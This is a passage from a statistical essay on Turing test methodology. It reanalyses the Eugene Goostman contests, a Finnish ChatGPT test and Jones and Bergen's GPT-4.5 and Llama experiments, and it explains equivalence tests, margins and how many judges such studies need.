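The values of *p* that satisfy this run from 19% to 51%, so Eugene's true rate could be far below or far above the 30% mark. The other two counts give similarly wide intervals, 10% to 37% for the six "human" verdicts and 27% to 61% for the thirteen judges who made any kind of error. All three intervals include 30%, so changing the scoring rule doesn't show whether Eugene's true rate was above or below the mark.

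An exact binomial test leads to the same conclusion. Under the null hypothesis that Eugene's true rate is 30%, the chance of ten or more successes in 30 games is 41%, so the result is hardly evidence that Eugene was above the pass mark. It is stronger evidence against lower rates. A machine with a true rate of 20% would reach ten only about 6% of the time, so a rate well under 20% is unlikely if "unsure" counts as a success.

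To exceed 30% significantly, Eugene would have needed 14 successes out of 30, or 47%. Thirteen would not have been enough, because a machine with a true success rate of 30% gets 13 or more about 8% of the time. For 14 or more, the chance is 4%. A contest of this size can confirm that a machine beats 30% only if it does so by a wide margin, and showing a smaller excess takes more judges.

Eugene's pass depended on one verdict. Nine out of 30 is exactly 30%, which falls short of the organisers' aim of "more than 30%", so Eugene would have failed if one of the four unsure judges had written "machine". If Eugene's true rate is exactly one third, it would fail about 43% of new contests with 30 similar judges by getting nine successes or fewer.

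Warwick and Shah might not be troubled by this. In their 2016 paper, they argue that what matters is how the machine performs on the day, not whether it impresses someone who reads the transcripts or a reporter who tries the chatbot online. That is a fair way to run a competition, but Turing's forecast was about an average judge's "chance" of being right, and 30 verdicts are too few to tell whether it came true.

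### The best of five programs

Five machines took part in the contest, and the organisers wanted to know whether any of them could pass. The calculations so far have treated Eugene as the only one. According to Warwick and Shah, Eugene scored 33% (10 judges), Elbot 27% (8), JFred 20% (6), Ultra Hal 13% (4) and Cleverbot 7% (2).

The highest of several scores is usually higher than the true rate behind it, because the program that comes first has often had luck as well as skill. To calculate the size of this effect, suppose that all five programs were equally good, so that any differences in their scores were due to chance. The table shows how often a particular program would then reach ten successes in 30 games, and how often at least one of the five would.

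| True rate of all five programs | A particular program reaches ten | At least one of the five reaches ten |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1% | 5% |
| 20% | 6% | 27% |
| 25% | 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 41% | 93% |

If all five programs had a true rate of 25%, below the 30% pass mark, the chance that at least one would pass was still about two in three. That rate is a little high, because the five together fooled judges in 30 of 150 games, or 20%. At 20%, the chance of at least one pass is 27%, more than four times the chance for a single program. To allow for the five attempts, a cautious experimenter would require a p-value of 0.01 instead of 0.05 from the winner, which would take 16 successes instead of 14.

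The last column assumes that the programs' scores are independent, but they aren't quite, because the same 30 judges assessed all five programs. Warwick and Shah's 2016 paper shows that Judges 21 and 29, who both failed to recognise Eugene as a machine, also took JFred for a human. An easily fooled panel would raise all five scores together, so the true chance of at least one pass is probably somewhat lower than the table gives.

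Were the programs really equally good? A chi-squared test compares the observed counts with the six successes and 24 failures that each program would have had if the 30 successes had been shared out equally. For each count, the test squares the difference and divides it by the expected number:

χ² = (4² + 2² + 0² + 2² + 4²)/6 + (4² + 2² + 0² + 2² + 4²)/24 = 8.3

With five programs, the sum has to reach about 9.5 to be significant at the 5% level. The p-value is 0.08, so the contest did not clearly show that any program was better than another, or that they were all equal. Cleverbot may well have been worse than the rest, and comparing the programs judge by judge might show a clearer difference.

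Eugene's lead also depends on how the "unsure" verdicts are counted. The 2016 paper reports that no judge called Cleverbot human, so its two successes were both "unsure", and one of them must be the game in which it sent no replies. Judges 5 and 14 were unsure about Elbot, which leaves Elbot at most six "human" verdicts, the same number as Eugene. JFred also had at most six. If only "human" verdicts count, Eugene came first by a small margin at best and may have tied.

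Eugene had also come first at the organisers' previous event, in 2012, so it was probably among the better chatbots of its time. But a true rate between 20% and 30% would explain its record about as well as a true rate above 30%.

### From 25% to 33%

Warwick and Shah describe a "steady improvement" in the best machine's score over their three contests, usually given as 25% in 2008, 29.17% in 2012 and 33% in 2014. Each figure comes from a small number of verdicts, and they don't all measure the same thing, so they are weak evidence of a trend that would make the 2014 result more believable.

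The 25% was Elbot's score, though it is sometimes given as Eugene's earlier result. The 2008 contest was the final of that year's Loebner Prize, held at the University of Reading with five programs. The Independent reported that Elbot fooled three of the 12 judges. *Winner of 2008 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence* (Shah, 2009) reports that Eugene came second and convinced one judge, a journalist from The Times. Eugene's score was therefore 1 of 12, or 8%.

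With 12 judges, each verdict is worth more than eight percentage points. One more would have taken Elbot to 33%, and a pass might have been announced six years earlier. Individual witnesses also had a large influence. In a reply to a reader, Shah said that the Times journalist had mistaken Eugene for a human when comparing it with a woman who was not a native English speaker, and that a judge had made the same mistake when comparing Elbot with her. She was therefore the human witness in at least two of the four games that Elbot and Eugene won between them.

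Elbot's score also has the best-of-five problem, and the smaller panel makes it worse. If each of the five programs in 2008 had a true 10% chance of fooling a judge, at least one would fool three or more of the 12 judges about 44% of the time.

Owano (2012), in *Chatbot Eugene put to Turing test wins first prize*, reported that Eugene scored 29% in the 2012 contest at Bletchley Park, just short of the 30% mark, and that there were 30 judges. The more exact score of 29.17% can't be a share of 30 verdicts, because eight of 30 is 26.7% and nine is 30%. It matches seven of 24.

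The 24 probably comes from the design of the contest, which Shah, Warwick and colleagues describe in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*. They mixed several formats to find out which was hardest for the machines. Of the 180 tests, 60 paired a machine with a human, 30 paired two machines and 30 paired two humans. In the other 60, the judge questioned a single witness, which was a machine half the time. If the five programs took part equally often, each appeared 12 times beside a human and 12 times beside another machine, or 24 times in paired tests. Eugene's 29% would then include many games in which the judge had no human to compare Eugene with, whereas every game in 2014 included one.

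Shah and colleagues also report that in 2012 the five programs fooled the judge in eight of the 60 games between a machine and a human, or 13%. In 2014 the total was 30 of 150, or 20%. This is probably the fairest comparison between the two events, since it uses the same format and doesn't single out the winning program. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. Part of the rise may come from the scoring, because the 2014 total includes "unsure" verdicts, while the eight games from 2012 were all outright deceptions.

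In the 30 tests with a single machine, judges called it human five times and were unsure twice. Shah and colleagues reported the rate as 23% with the unsure verdicts and 17% without them. They concluded that the paired test was harder for the machines, as they had predicted. It may be, but with samples this small, chance could also explain the difference between 23% and the paired test's 13%.

| Contest | Best program | Successes | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
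|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Elbot | 3 of 12 | 25% | 9% to 53% |
| 2012 | Eugene Goostman | 7 of 24 (inferred) | 29% | 15% to 49% |
| 2014 | Eugene Goostman | 10 of 30 | 33% | 19% to 51% |

The intervals overlap almost completely. If the best program's true rate had been the same in all three years, counts at least as different as these would occur about 86% of the time. The trend also depends on whether "unsure" verdicts count. Both reports of the 2008 final describe Elbot's three judges as deceived, with no mention of "unsure". By that standard, the best score in 2014 was 6 of 30, or 20%, which is lower than in 2008, though that difference is also too small to distinguish from chance.

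Eugene's own record looks more like progress, from 1 of 12 in 2008 to 10 of 30 in 2014. But by an exact test, chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about 10% of the time. Eugene may have improved, since its developers had six years to work on it, but the contests can't show how much of the change was due to their work. The same five programs took part in 2012 and 2014, though Warwick and Shah note in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* that the judges and human witnesses were different people. A higher score could therefore also come from judges who were easier to fool or from duller human witnesses.

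## Why "no better than chance" is not enough for a pass

Eugene Goostman had to score above a fixed pass mark. Recent three-party tests use 50% instead, usually with a significance test, and the machine passes unless judges identify it significantly more often than they would by guessing. The machine therefore passes whenever the test fails to reject the null hypothesis that judges do no better than chance, so a test too small or too carelessly run to reject it will pass almost any machine.

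### How a weak test produces a pass

Suppose judges can tell a machine from a person in 60% of games. An experimenter who runs ten games and applies a one-sided test at the 5% level will fail to detect the difference 95% of the time and declare a pass. The machine passes 71% of the time with 30 games, 38% with 100 and about 1% with 400. It is equally detectable in all four tests, so an experimenter can make a pass more likely by recruiting fewer judges.

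Careless judges have a similar effect. If attentive judges can identify another machine in 70% of games, its chance of passing a test with 100 such judges is below 1%. If half of the judges click at random, the overall accuracy falls to 60% and the chance of a pass rises to 38%.

Hayes and Ford raised this objection in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), long before any machine came close to 50%. Psychology students learn early "never to design an experiment to detect nothing", they wrote, and the imitation game is such an experiment. If judges find no difference, a critic can always reply that better questions would have revealed one. Hayes and Ford also argued that such a test can't measure partial progress. That goes too far, because a machine with a fooling rate of 40% is closer to 50% than one with 20%, and the only difficulty is proving that a machine has reached 50%.

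Recent evidence suggests that judges can perform close to chance even on texts that differ quite clearly. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people a short story with two written answers about it, one from a person and one from an OpenAI model, and asked which was which. They scored the judges on a scale where zero means guessing. When the task was to pick the human answer, judges scored 1.10 against GPT-4 but only 0.27 against the newer GPT-5. Yet a simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. GPT-5 also did far better than people as a judge. The study used single answers rather than conversations.

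A score of 0.27 was still significantly above zero in a project with more than 3,800 human judges. Researchers with only a few dozen verdicts would probably have missed this difference and reported that people can't tell GPT-5 from a human.

People often misread a non-significant result as "no difference". Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, checked 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect" and found that almost all based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

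### The Finnish test of ChatGPT 5.2

A test in Finland in May 2026 shows how little such a pass can mean when the sample is small. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. They preregistered this prediction, putting it on record with their planned analysis. They also set the rule in advance that ChatGPT would pass if the judges' final verdicts did not differ significantly from chance.

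Thirty-six people completed the test. Each judged one game and also served as the human witness in someone else's. The judge typed a question, saw an answer from each witness, and said which one was human. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 4. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. ChatGPT had written its own persona prompt, for a Finnish adult under 35 who chats casually and sometimes forgets things. The software also prompted it to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue.

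Segersven and Henttonen measured accuracy with the identification ratio, a standard score in sociological research that uses the imitation game to study social groups:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A verdict with the lowest confidence rating counts as undecided. The ratio is 1 if every judge is right, −1 if every judge is wrong, and 0 if equal numbers are right and wrong. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the ratio was 1/36, or about 0.03.

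To test whether the ratio differed from zero, Segersven and Henttonen scored each judge as 1, 0 or −1. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.97. Dividing it by √36 gives a standard error of 0.16, so the observed ratio was about a fifth of a standard error from zero (p = 0.865). ChatGPT had therefore passed under the preregistered rule.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. If an undecided verdict counts as half right, these limits correspond to judges being right 35% and 68% of the time. The final verdicts are therefore consistent with judges who are usually fooled, judges who can only guess, and judges who pick out the human about two times in three.

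If Finnish judges' true accuracy at identifying the human were 60%, a test of this size would have detected it only about one time in five. Even at 70%, it would have missed the difference in roughly three tests out of ten. Preregistration stopped Segersven and Henttonen from changing the rule afterwards, and they predicted a failure, so it is hard to accuse them of wanting a pass. But a machine that judges could tell from a human 60% of the time would usually have passed under their rule.

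The 178 verdicts given after individual questions are more informative, because averaging several verdicts from each judge reduces the noise. The mean ratio per judge was −0.03, with an interval from about −0.21 to 0.15, which corresponds to accuracies of 40% to 57%. That is fairly good evidence that judges could not identify the human 60% of the time from single answers. It doesn't show how well they could do with a whole conversation, which is what the final verdicts tested.

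The judges' reasons also suggest that they noticed a difference and misread it. In 23 of the 178 verdicts, they mentioned colloquial Finnish, always as a sign that the witness was human. Two of these verdicts were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. People who were guessing would very rarely do so badly. The more colloquial answer usually came from ChatGPT, so a judge who knew this could have used the same clue to identify it. Segersven and Henttonen found that judges did better than chance when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes. An overall score can therefore be near zero because helpful and misleading clues cancel out.

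The test had no weak machine for comparison, so it did not directly check whether the judges were paying attention. Their written reasons and their consistent mistake about colloquial language suggest that most of them were.

### Six machines and 1,023 games

The three-party study by Jones and Bergen is much larger, and its strongest result doesn't rely on a null hypothesis. They ran the five-minute experiment first with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and then with 158 online workers from Prolific. They preregistered the same main hypotheses for both groups and treated the second experiment as a replication of the first.

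Each participant played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as a human witness, in a random order. Chance also decided the pairings as far as possible, so the researchers could not match a favoured machine with gullible judges or dull human opponents. In their four rounds as judge, participants met one machine from each of these groups:

- ELIZA or GPT-4o without a persona
- GPT-4.5 or Llama without a persona
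- Llama with a persona
- GPT-4.5 with a persona

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are OpenAI models, and Llama here means Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. No judge met the same machine twice, so each verdict on a machine came from a different person. By design, the two machines with personas played about twice as many games as each of the others.

The basic prompt told a model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It included information the human players would have, such as recent news and what participants were being paid. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

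Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona and these models because they did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven language models. Luck had probably inflated those early scores, as it probably inflated Eugene's when Eugene came first of five programs. Jones and Bergen then tested the winners again on new people, and the new rates are free of this inflation because luck in one set of games doesn't carry over to the next. The rates don't show how the same models would do with a different persona.

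The table gives the number of games in which judges took the machine for the human. The intervals are Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Machine | Students | 95% interval | Online workers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 60% to 77% | 111 of 147 (76%) | 68% to 82% |
| Llama with persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 36% to 55% | 90 of 139 (65%) | 57% to 72% |
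| Llama without persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 16% to 40% | 33 of 70 (47%) | 36% to 59% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 18% to 40% | 32 of 76 (42%) | 32% to 53% |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 11% to 30% | 20 of 73 (27%) | 18% to 39% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 9% to 29% | 18 of 71 (25%) | 17% to 37% |

Across both groups, the fooling rate was 73% for GPT-4.5 with a persona and 56% for Llama with a persona. Jones and Bergen concluded that both had passed, because neither rate was significantly below 50% in either group. They later reported that the result also held in 15-minute games, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5.

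Under this rule, a machine can pass because it played too few games. Online workers took GPT-4.5 without a persona for the human in 42% of games, but with only 76 games this was not significantly below 50% (p = 0.09). If it had played twice as many games, as the version with a persona did, the same 42% would have been significantly below 50% and it would have failed. Jones and Bergen don't say that it passed, since students caught it easily, but they call it "indistinguishable from humans" in the online group. The interval from 32% to 53% is too wide to support that description.

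### What catching ELIZA proves

Jones and Bergen acknowledge that the pass rule "requires confirming a null result". They address this, as in their GPT-4 study, by also testing ELIZA. Judges took ELIZA for the human in only 23% of games, significantly less than half in both groups, so they must have been making some effort and the format must have let them identify at least some machines. The Finnish test would have been more convincing with a check like this.

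But ELIZA's shortfall is easy to detect because it is 27 points below the 50% mark. Llama's 45% among students is only five points below. If that were its true rate, an ordinary one-sided test on 108 games would detect the shortfall only about 27% of the time.

Jones and Bergen made their test somewhat stricter in their preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Testing two machines gives two chances of an undeserved pass, so they halved the p-values, which makes it easier for a machine to fail. They call this a "reverse-Bonferroni" correction because the usual Bonferroni correction for multiple tests works in the opposite direction. It reduced the p-value for Llama among students from 0.17 to 0.08, still above 0.05. The correction raises the chance of detecting a true rate of 45% to about 42%, so the test would still miss it more often than not.

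ELIZA's score also gives a rough idea of how often students guessed. Suppose students chose ELIZA only when they were guessing. Guessers would choose it half the time, so a fooling rate of 18% would mean that about 37% of the verdicts were guesses. If the same share guessed in the Llama games, Llama's fooling rate among the attentive students would be about 43% instead of 45%. This is close to a worst case, because many people who chose ELIZA gave a reason, and some of them thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic.

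A more demanding check would use a machine that is only slightly worse than people, with a known fooling rate of perhaps 40%. If judges in a new experiment caught that machine but failed to catch another, their failure would be much stronger evidence that the other machine is hard to tell from people. Such a machine is harder to find than ELIZA, and its fooling rate might change with the judges. The models without personas were the closest to such a machine. Students caught both, which suggests that the student experiment could detect gaps of 20 points or more, but this result is weak evidence about gaps of five points.

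### Preferred to people, or merely not caught

The passes of GPT-4.5 and Llama rest on different kinds of evidence. Judges in both groups chose GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human significantly more than half the time. If the students had been guessing, the chance of their choosing it in 74 or more of 107 games would be below one in 10,000. This is an ordinary significant result, so GPT-4.5's pass doesn't depend on accepting a null hypothesis.

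Careless judges can't explain GPT-4.5's score either. Random clicking pulls every rate towards 50%, so without it GPT-4.5 would probably have scored even higher. Jones and Bergen's earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), used a single witness per game and suggested requiring a machine to beat chance as the more conservative solution to the null-hypothesis problem. None of the models in that study beat chance.

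Llama's results are mixed. It also beat 50% among online workers, with 90 verdicts out of 139. Among students it had 49 of 108, and it passes there only because the difference from chance isn't significant. The interval runs from 36% to 55%, so the students may have been unable to tell Llama from their classmates, or they may have been able to identify the human more than 60% of the time. You can't see this in the combined 56%, which averages a clear success with an uncertain result.

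There is therefore good evidence that, in these conditions, people prefer GPT-4.5 to a human opponent and online workers prefer Llama to one. It is still unproven that students can't tell Llama from a person. To support that claim, an experimenter would have to show that any disadvantage Llama has is too small to matter.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an established one. YHEC (2021), a British health economics consultancy, defines an equivalence trial as one that aims to show that two treatments differ by a clinically unimportant amount. A non-inferiority trial aims only to show that one treatment is not worse than another by an important amount. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) advises drug companies on when they can use non-inferiority trials as evidence that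 a drug works.

No finite amount of data can prove that a fooling rate is exactly 50%, but data can show that it is close. The usual method, which Lakens explains, consists of two one-sided tests. For a fooling rate it works like this:

1. Before collecting any data, choose a margin, meaning the largest difference from 50% that would be too small to matter. With a margin of ten points, the acceptable range is 40% to 60%.
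2. Test the null hypothesis that the true rate is 40% or lower.
3. Test the null hypothesis that the true rate is 60% or higher.
4. Conclude that the rate is equivalent to 50% only if both tests reject their null hypothesis at the 5% level.

Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 40% and 60% gives the same answer. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% risk of error.

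A non-inferiority test leaves out step 3. It checks only whether the machine does at least nearly as well as a person, so a machine with a rate of 73% can pass. The test is suitable when the concern is deception, but not for showing that a machine is indistinguishable from a person.

In both tests the null hypothesis is now that a meaningful difference exists, and the machine fails unless the data reject it. A test with ten judges will almost never do so, which removes the reward for running a small study. Researchers can still benefit from running a careless one, because judges who click at random push the rate towards 50%, and with enough of them a poor machine will pass an equivalence test. Drug trials have the same weakness, since patients who don't take their pills make any two treatments look alike. An equivalence test therefore still needs a check like ELIZA.

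The next table applies both tests to the published counts, with a margin of ten points. For the Finnish test, it uses the final verdicts and counts each undecided verdict as half a success for ChatGPT.

| Machine and judges | Fooling rate | 90% interval | Non-inferior (above 40%) | Equivalent (40% to 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona, online workers | 76% | 69% to 81% | yes | no |
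| GPT-4.5 with persona, students | 69% | 61% to 76% | yes | no |
| Llama with persona, online workers | 65% | 58% to 71% | yes | not shown |
| Llama with persona, students | 45% | 38% to 53% | not shown | not shown |
| Llama without persona, online workers | 47% | 38% to 57% | not shown | not shown |
| GPT-4.5 without persona, online workers | 42% | 33% to 52% | not shown | not shown |
| ChatGPT 5.2, Finnish judges | 49% | 35% to 62% | not shown | not shown |

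All seven results meet the rule that judges must not be significantly better than chance. Only three show non-inferiority, and none shows equivalence. GPT-4.5 with a persona fails the equivalence test because its rate is clearly too high. The last four results are what Lakens calls undetermined, meaning the data show neither that the rate differs from 50% nor that it is close to 50%. The Finnish final verdicts are undetermined, even though their fooling rate of 49% looks like an almost perfect pass.

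An equivalence test can succeed when there are enough games. In the 2023 study, the best version of GPT-4 was judged human in 49.7% of 855 games. If we treat the games as independent, the 90% interval is about 47% to 53%, narrow enough to show equivalence to 50% even with a five-point margin. But this was a two-party test, so the margin has to be measured from the human baseline of 66%, and GPT-4 fell about 16 points short of that.

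### How to choose a margin

The ten-point margin used here is only an example, and a different margin can change the result. Llama would count as non-inferior among students with a margin of 13 points, and the Finnish result would need slightly more than 15. A researcher who picked the margin after seeing the data could produce a pass in either case, so researchers have to preregister the margin and give a reason that critics can examine.

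One approach is to ask what difference people notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from the treatment of back pain, where patients mark their pain on a line 100 millimetres long. They start to say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal" when the mark has moved by about nine millimetres, so researchers can treat a smaller change as unimportant.

Turing tests have no such established figure, but the variation among real people could provide one. Jones and Bergen point out that if two humans competed as witnesses, one might regularly seem more human because of their personality or way of writing. An experimenter could run many of these games and measure how far individual people typically depart from 50%. If ordinary people often scored 40% or 60% against each other, it would be unreasonable to require a machine to score closer to 50%. This seems the most natural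 margin for a claim of indistinguishability, though each person would have to play many games for their own rate to be reliable.

For someone concerned with fraud, the margin should depend on the harm. Judges correctly identify a machine with a fooling rate of 40% in 60 games out of 100, compared with 50 for a perfect imitation. That difference may be useful to a bank that talks to each customer many times, but almost worthless to someone who gets a single message from a stranger.

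Researchers who repeat an earlier study sometimes base the margin on that study's size. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, which repeated a brain stimulation experiment, used as its margin the effect size that the original had only a 33% chance of detecting. The original study was too small to reliably detect any effect below that size. For a repeat of the Finnish test, this method would give a margin of about 12 points.

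Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for choosing a margin can use the smallest effect that their sample is large enough to detect. This is practical in fields where nobody knows what size of effect matters, but it is a poor rule for a Turing test. A study with only 36 judges would get a wide margin, which is easier to meet, so running a small test would again be an advantage. It is better to fix the margin first and then work out how many judges it requires, even if that is more than the experimenter can recruit.

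### Bayesian alternatives

Bayesian methods can measure support for a null hypothesis directly. The Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) describes a common guideline that treats a factor of 3 in favour of the null hypothesis as moderate evidence and 10 as strong evidence.

The Bayes factor for a true rate of exactly 50% depends on the alternative it is compared with. For Llama's 49 wins in 108 games among students, the factor is about 5 in favour of 50% if the alternative treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Most of those rates were never plausible, and including ones like 5% or 95%, which predict the data badly, makes the result look like moderate evidence for a pass. If the alternative is that students have some ability to spot Llama, with a fooling rate anywhere between 30% and 50%, the factor drops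 to about 1.3, which is practically no evidence either way.

A Bayesian analysis can also estimate the probability that the true rate lies within a chosen margin. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, there is about an 88% probability that Llama's true rate among students is between 40% and 60%, and about a 12% probability that it is below 40%. The same calculation gives an 83% probability that the rate is below 50%, so the students probably had some ability to recognise Llama, though perhaps not much.

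## How many judges, and how many conversations each

Llama's 108 games against students were too few to show whether it did nearly as well as a person. An experimenter can calculate beforehand how many games would be enough, but must first decide what the test should prove and guess the machine's true fooling rate. The calculation assumes that verdicts are independent, but ten verdicts from one judge carry less information than one verdict from each of ten judges.

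### Calculating the number of verdicts

Suppose the aim is to show that a machine's fooling rate is above some mark *p*₀, when the true rate is *p*₁. A one-sided test at the 5% level succeeds if the observed share is at least 1.645 standard errors above *p*₀. The observed share will vary around *p*₁, and in 80% of experiments it will be higher than *p*₁ minus 0.842 standard errors. The test therefore has 80% power when these two points coincide, so that the distance from *p*₀ to *p*₁ is just large enough to hold both stretches. Each standard error has √*n* in its denominator, and solving for *n* gives:

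*n* = [ 1.645 × √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) ) + 0.842 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ) ]² / ( *p*₁ − *p*₀ )²

Take a machine that really fools 40% of judges, and an experimenter who wants to show that it beats 30%:

1. √(0.30 × 0.70) = 0.458, and 1.645 times this is 0.754.
2. √(0.40 × 0.60) = 0.490, and 0.842 times this is 0.412.
3. The two add up to 1.166.
4. Dividing by the difference of 0.10 gives 11.66.
5. The square of 11.66 is 136.

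So the experimenter needs 136 verdicts. The table gives the number for other claims, always with a 5% one-sided error and 80% power.

| Claim | True fooling rate | Independent verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 30% | 33.3% | 1,192 |
| Above 30% | 40% | 136 |
| Above 30% | 50% | 35 |
| Below 50%, so judges beat chance | 45% | 617 |
| Below 50%, so judges beat chance | 40% | 153 |
| Above 40% (non-inferior, ten-point margin) | 50% | 151 |
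| Between 40% and 60% (equivalent, ten-point margin) | 50% | 210 |
| Between 45% and 55% (equivalent, five-point margin) | 50% | 852 |
| At most ten points below a separate human baseline | 50% for both | 310 in each group |

(A common shortcut uses the same variance for both terms, which raises the three figures for non-inferiority and equivalence to about 155, 214 and 856. With only a few dozen verdicts, an exact binomial test may need several more than the formula gives, because judges come in whole numbers.)

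Showing equivalence takes more verdicts than showing non-inferiority because two statistical tests have to succeed instead of one. Each test needs 90% power to give an 80% chance that both succeed, so 1.282 replaces 0.842 in the formula.

The test in the last row needs about 620 verdicts in total, roughly four times as many as a forced-choice test with the same margin, because the human baseline has its own sampling error. In the two-party study of GPT-4, Jones and Bergen aimed for 100 games per kind of witness after exclusions. If GPT-4 had truly equalled the 67% that real people scored, a study with 100 verdicts per group would have had only about a 44% chance of showing that it was within ten points of them. The study was still large enough to detect the 13-point gap it found.

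The number of judges needed ranges from 35 to 1,192 in the table, whose first three rows all concern the 30% mark. Moving the true rate from 50% to one third multiplies the requirement by 34, because the formula squares the distance between the true rate and the mark. The experimenter doesn't know the true rate in advance. If they plan for 40% and collect 136 verdicts, but the true rate is one third, the test will detect that the rate is above the mark only about 22% of the time. Raising the power to 90% increases the number needed for a true rate of 40% from 136 to 191.

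Thirty judges, the number in the 2014 contest, is a reasonable size for detecting a machine that fools half its judges, with about a 71% chance of a significant result. If Eugene's true rate was one third, the contest had a 9% chance of showing that this was above 30%. The jury of twelve that Warwick and Shah inferred from Turing's wording is less likely to detect a successful machine. Seven of the twelve would have to be wrong for a significant result, and the chance of that is only 39% for a machine with a true rate of 50%.

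An experimenter who wants to estimate the rate rather than test it against a mark can calculate the number of verdicts needed from the desired margin of error. Measuring a rate near 30% to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 1.96² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.05², or 323 verdicts. At five minutes a game, that is about 27 hours of conversation, compared with about 100 hours for the 1,192 verdicts in the first row. Estimating the rate is often the better plan because it doesn't require a guess about which side of a mark the machine is on.

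### Several verdicts from one judge

If 30 people play ten games each, their 300 verdicts are not independent. Some people are easily fooled and others are suspicious of everybody, so a judge's first verdict on a machine helps to predict the second.

Let *r* be the correlation between two verdicts by the same judge on the same machine. If *r* is 0, one verdict doesn't help predict the other, and if *r* is 1, a judge always repeats the first verdict, so later games add no information. In between, *r* measures how much judges differ. With an average fooling rate of 50%, a correlation of 0.1 means that the judges' individual rates have a standard deviation of about 16 points, so it would be common to find one judge who is fooled a third of the time and another who is fooled two thirds of the time.

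Suppose each judge gives *m* verdicts. If they were independent, the variance of the judge's total would be *mp*(1 − *p*). Correlation adds *rp*(1 − *p*) for every ordered pair of different verdicts, and there are *m*(*m* − 1) such pairs. The total variance is therefore

*mp*(1 − *p*) × [ 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* ]

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of verdicts by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent verdicts that would be equally informative. If 30 judges give ten verdicts each and *r* = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 300 verdicts are as informative as about 158 independent ones.

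| Verdicts from each of 30 judges | Total | Effective if *r* = 0.02 | Effective if *r* = 0.1 | Effective if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 150 | 139 | 107 | 68 |
| 10 | 300 | 254 | 158 | 81 |
| 20 | 600 | 435 | 207 | 90 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 1,007 | 275 | 98 |
| No limit | – | 1,500 | 300 | 100 |

The last row is the number of judges divided by *r*. At *r* = 0.1, thirty judges can never give more than 300 effective verdicts, however many conversations each one has. Unlimited conversations would establish these 30 people's rates exactly, but the experimenter would still have only 30 people from whom to estimate the average of everyone else. Showing equivalence within five points requires 852 effective verdicts, and so at least 86 judges at that correlation.

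Repeated verdicts don't explain the 2014 result. Each of the 30 judges met Eugene once, so *m* was 1 and the design effect was also 1. The organisers' score had a wide interval, from 19% to 51%, because there were only 30 judges.

The Finnish test of ChatGPT allows a rough estimate of *r*. Its 36 judges gave 178 verdicts during their games, about five each. Segersven and Henttonen averaged each judge's verdicts first, the simplest way to handle dependence, and their interval implies a standard error of about 0.09. If the verdicts had been independent and as variable as the final ones, the standard error would have been about 0.073. Squaring the ratio of the two gives a design effect of about 1.5, which corresponds to an *r* of a little over 0.1. With so few judges, the data are consistent with any value from zero to about 0.4. Each judge also questioned the same two witnesses throughout,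 so part of the correlation may come from the witnesses.

Other results also suggest that judges differ in ability. In Jones and Bergen's three-party study, students who thought they had been accurate tended to be more accurate, which couldn't happen if everyone had the same ability. Online workers showed no such relationship. A value around 0.1 seems sensible for planning, and a cautious experimenter would also check what happens at 0.3.

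### More judges or more conversations

For a given number of verdicts, more judges are always at least as good as more conversations per judge. Recruiting people costs money, though, and once somebody has read the instructions and learnt to use the software, another five minutes of their time is cheap. If a new judge costs *c* times as much as a conversation, a fixed budget gives the smallest standard error when the number of conversations per judge is about

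*m* = √( *c*(1 − *r*)/*r* )

When recruiting and briefing a judge costs as much as two conversations, the best number of conversations per judge is about four at *r* = 0.1, two at *r* = 0.3 and ten at *r* = 0.02. At *r* = 0.1, showing that a machine with a true rate of 40% beats 30% would take 136 judges with one conversation each, 45 with four each, or 26 with ten each. The last option needs the fewest judges but about 260 conversations in total.

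The formula assumes that a judge's tenth game is like the first, but judges may improve with practice or get bored. In Jones and Bergen's data, the number of games a judge had completed was significantly related to accuracy among online workers but not among students. An experimenter who wants to know how well unprepared people judge a machine should give most weight to first games, in which case even a very small *r* doesn't justify a long series of games per judge.

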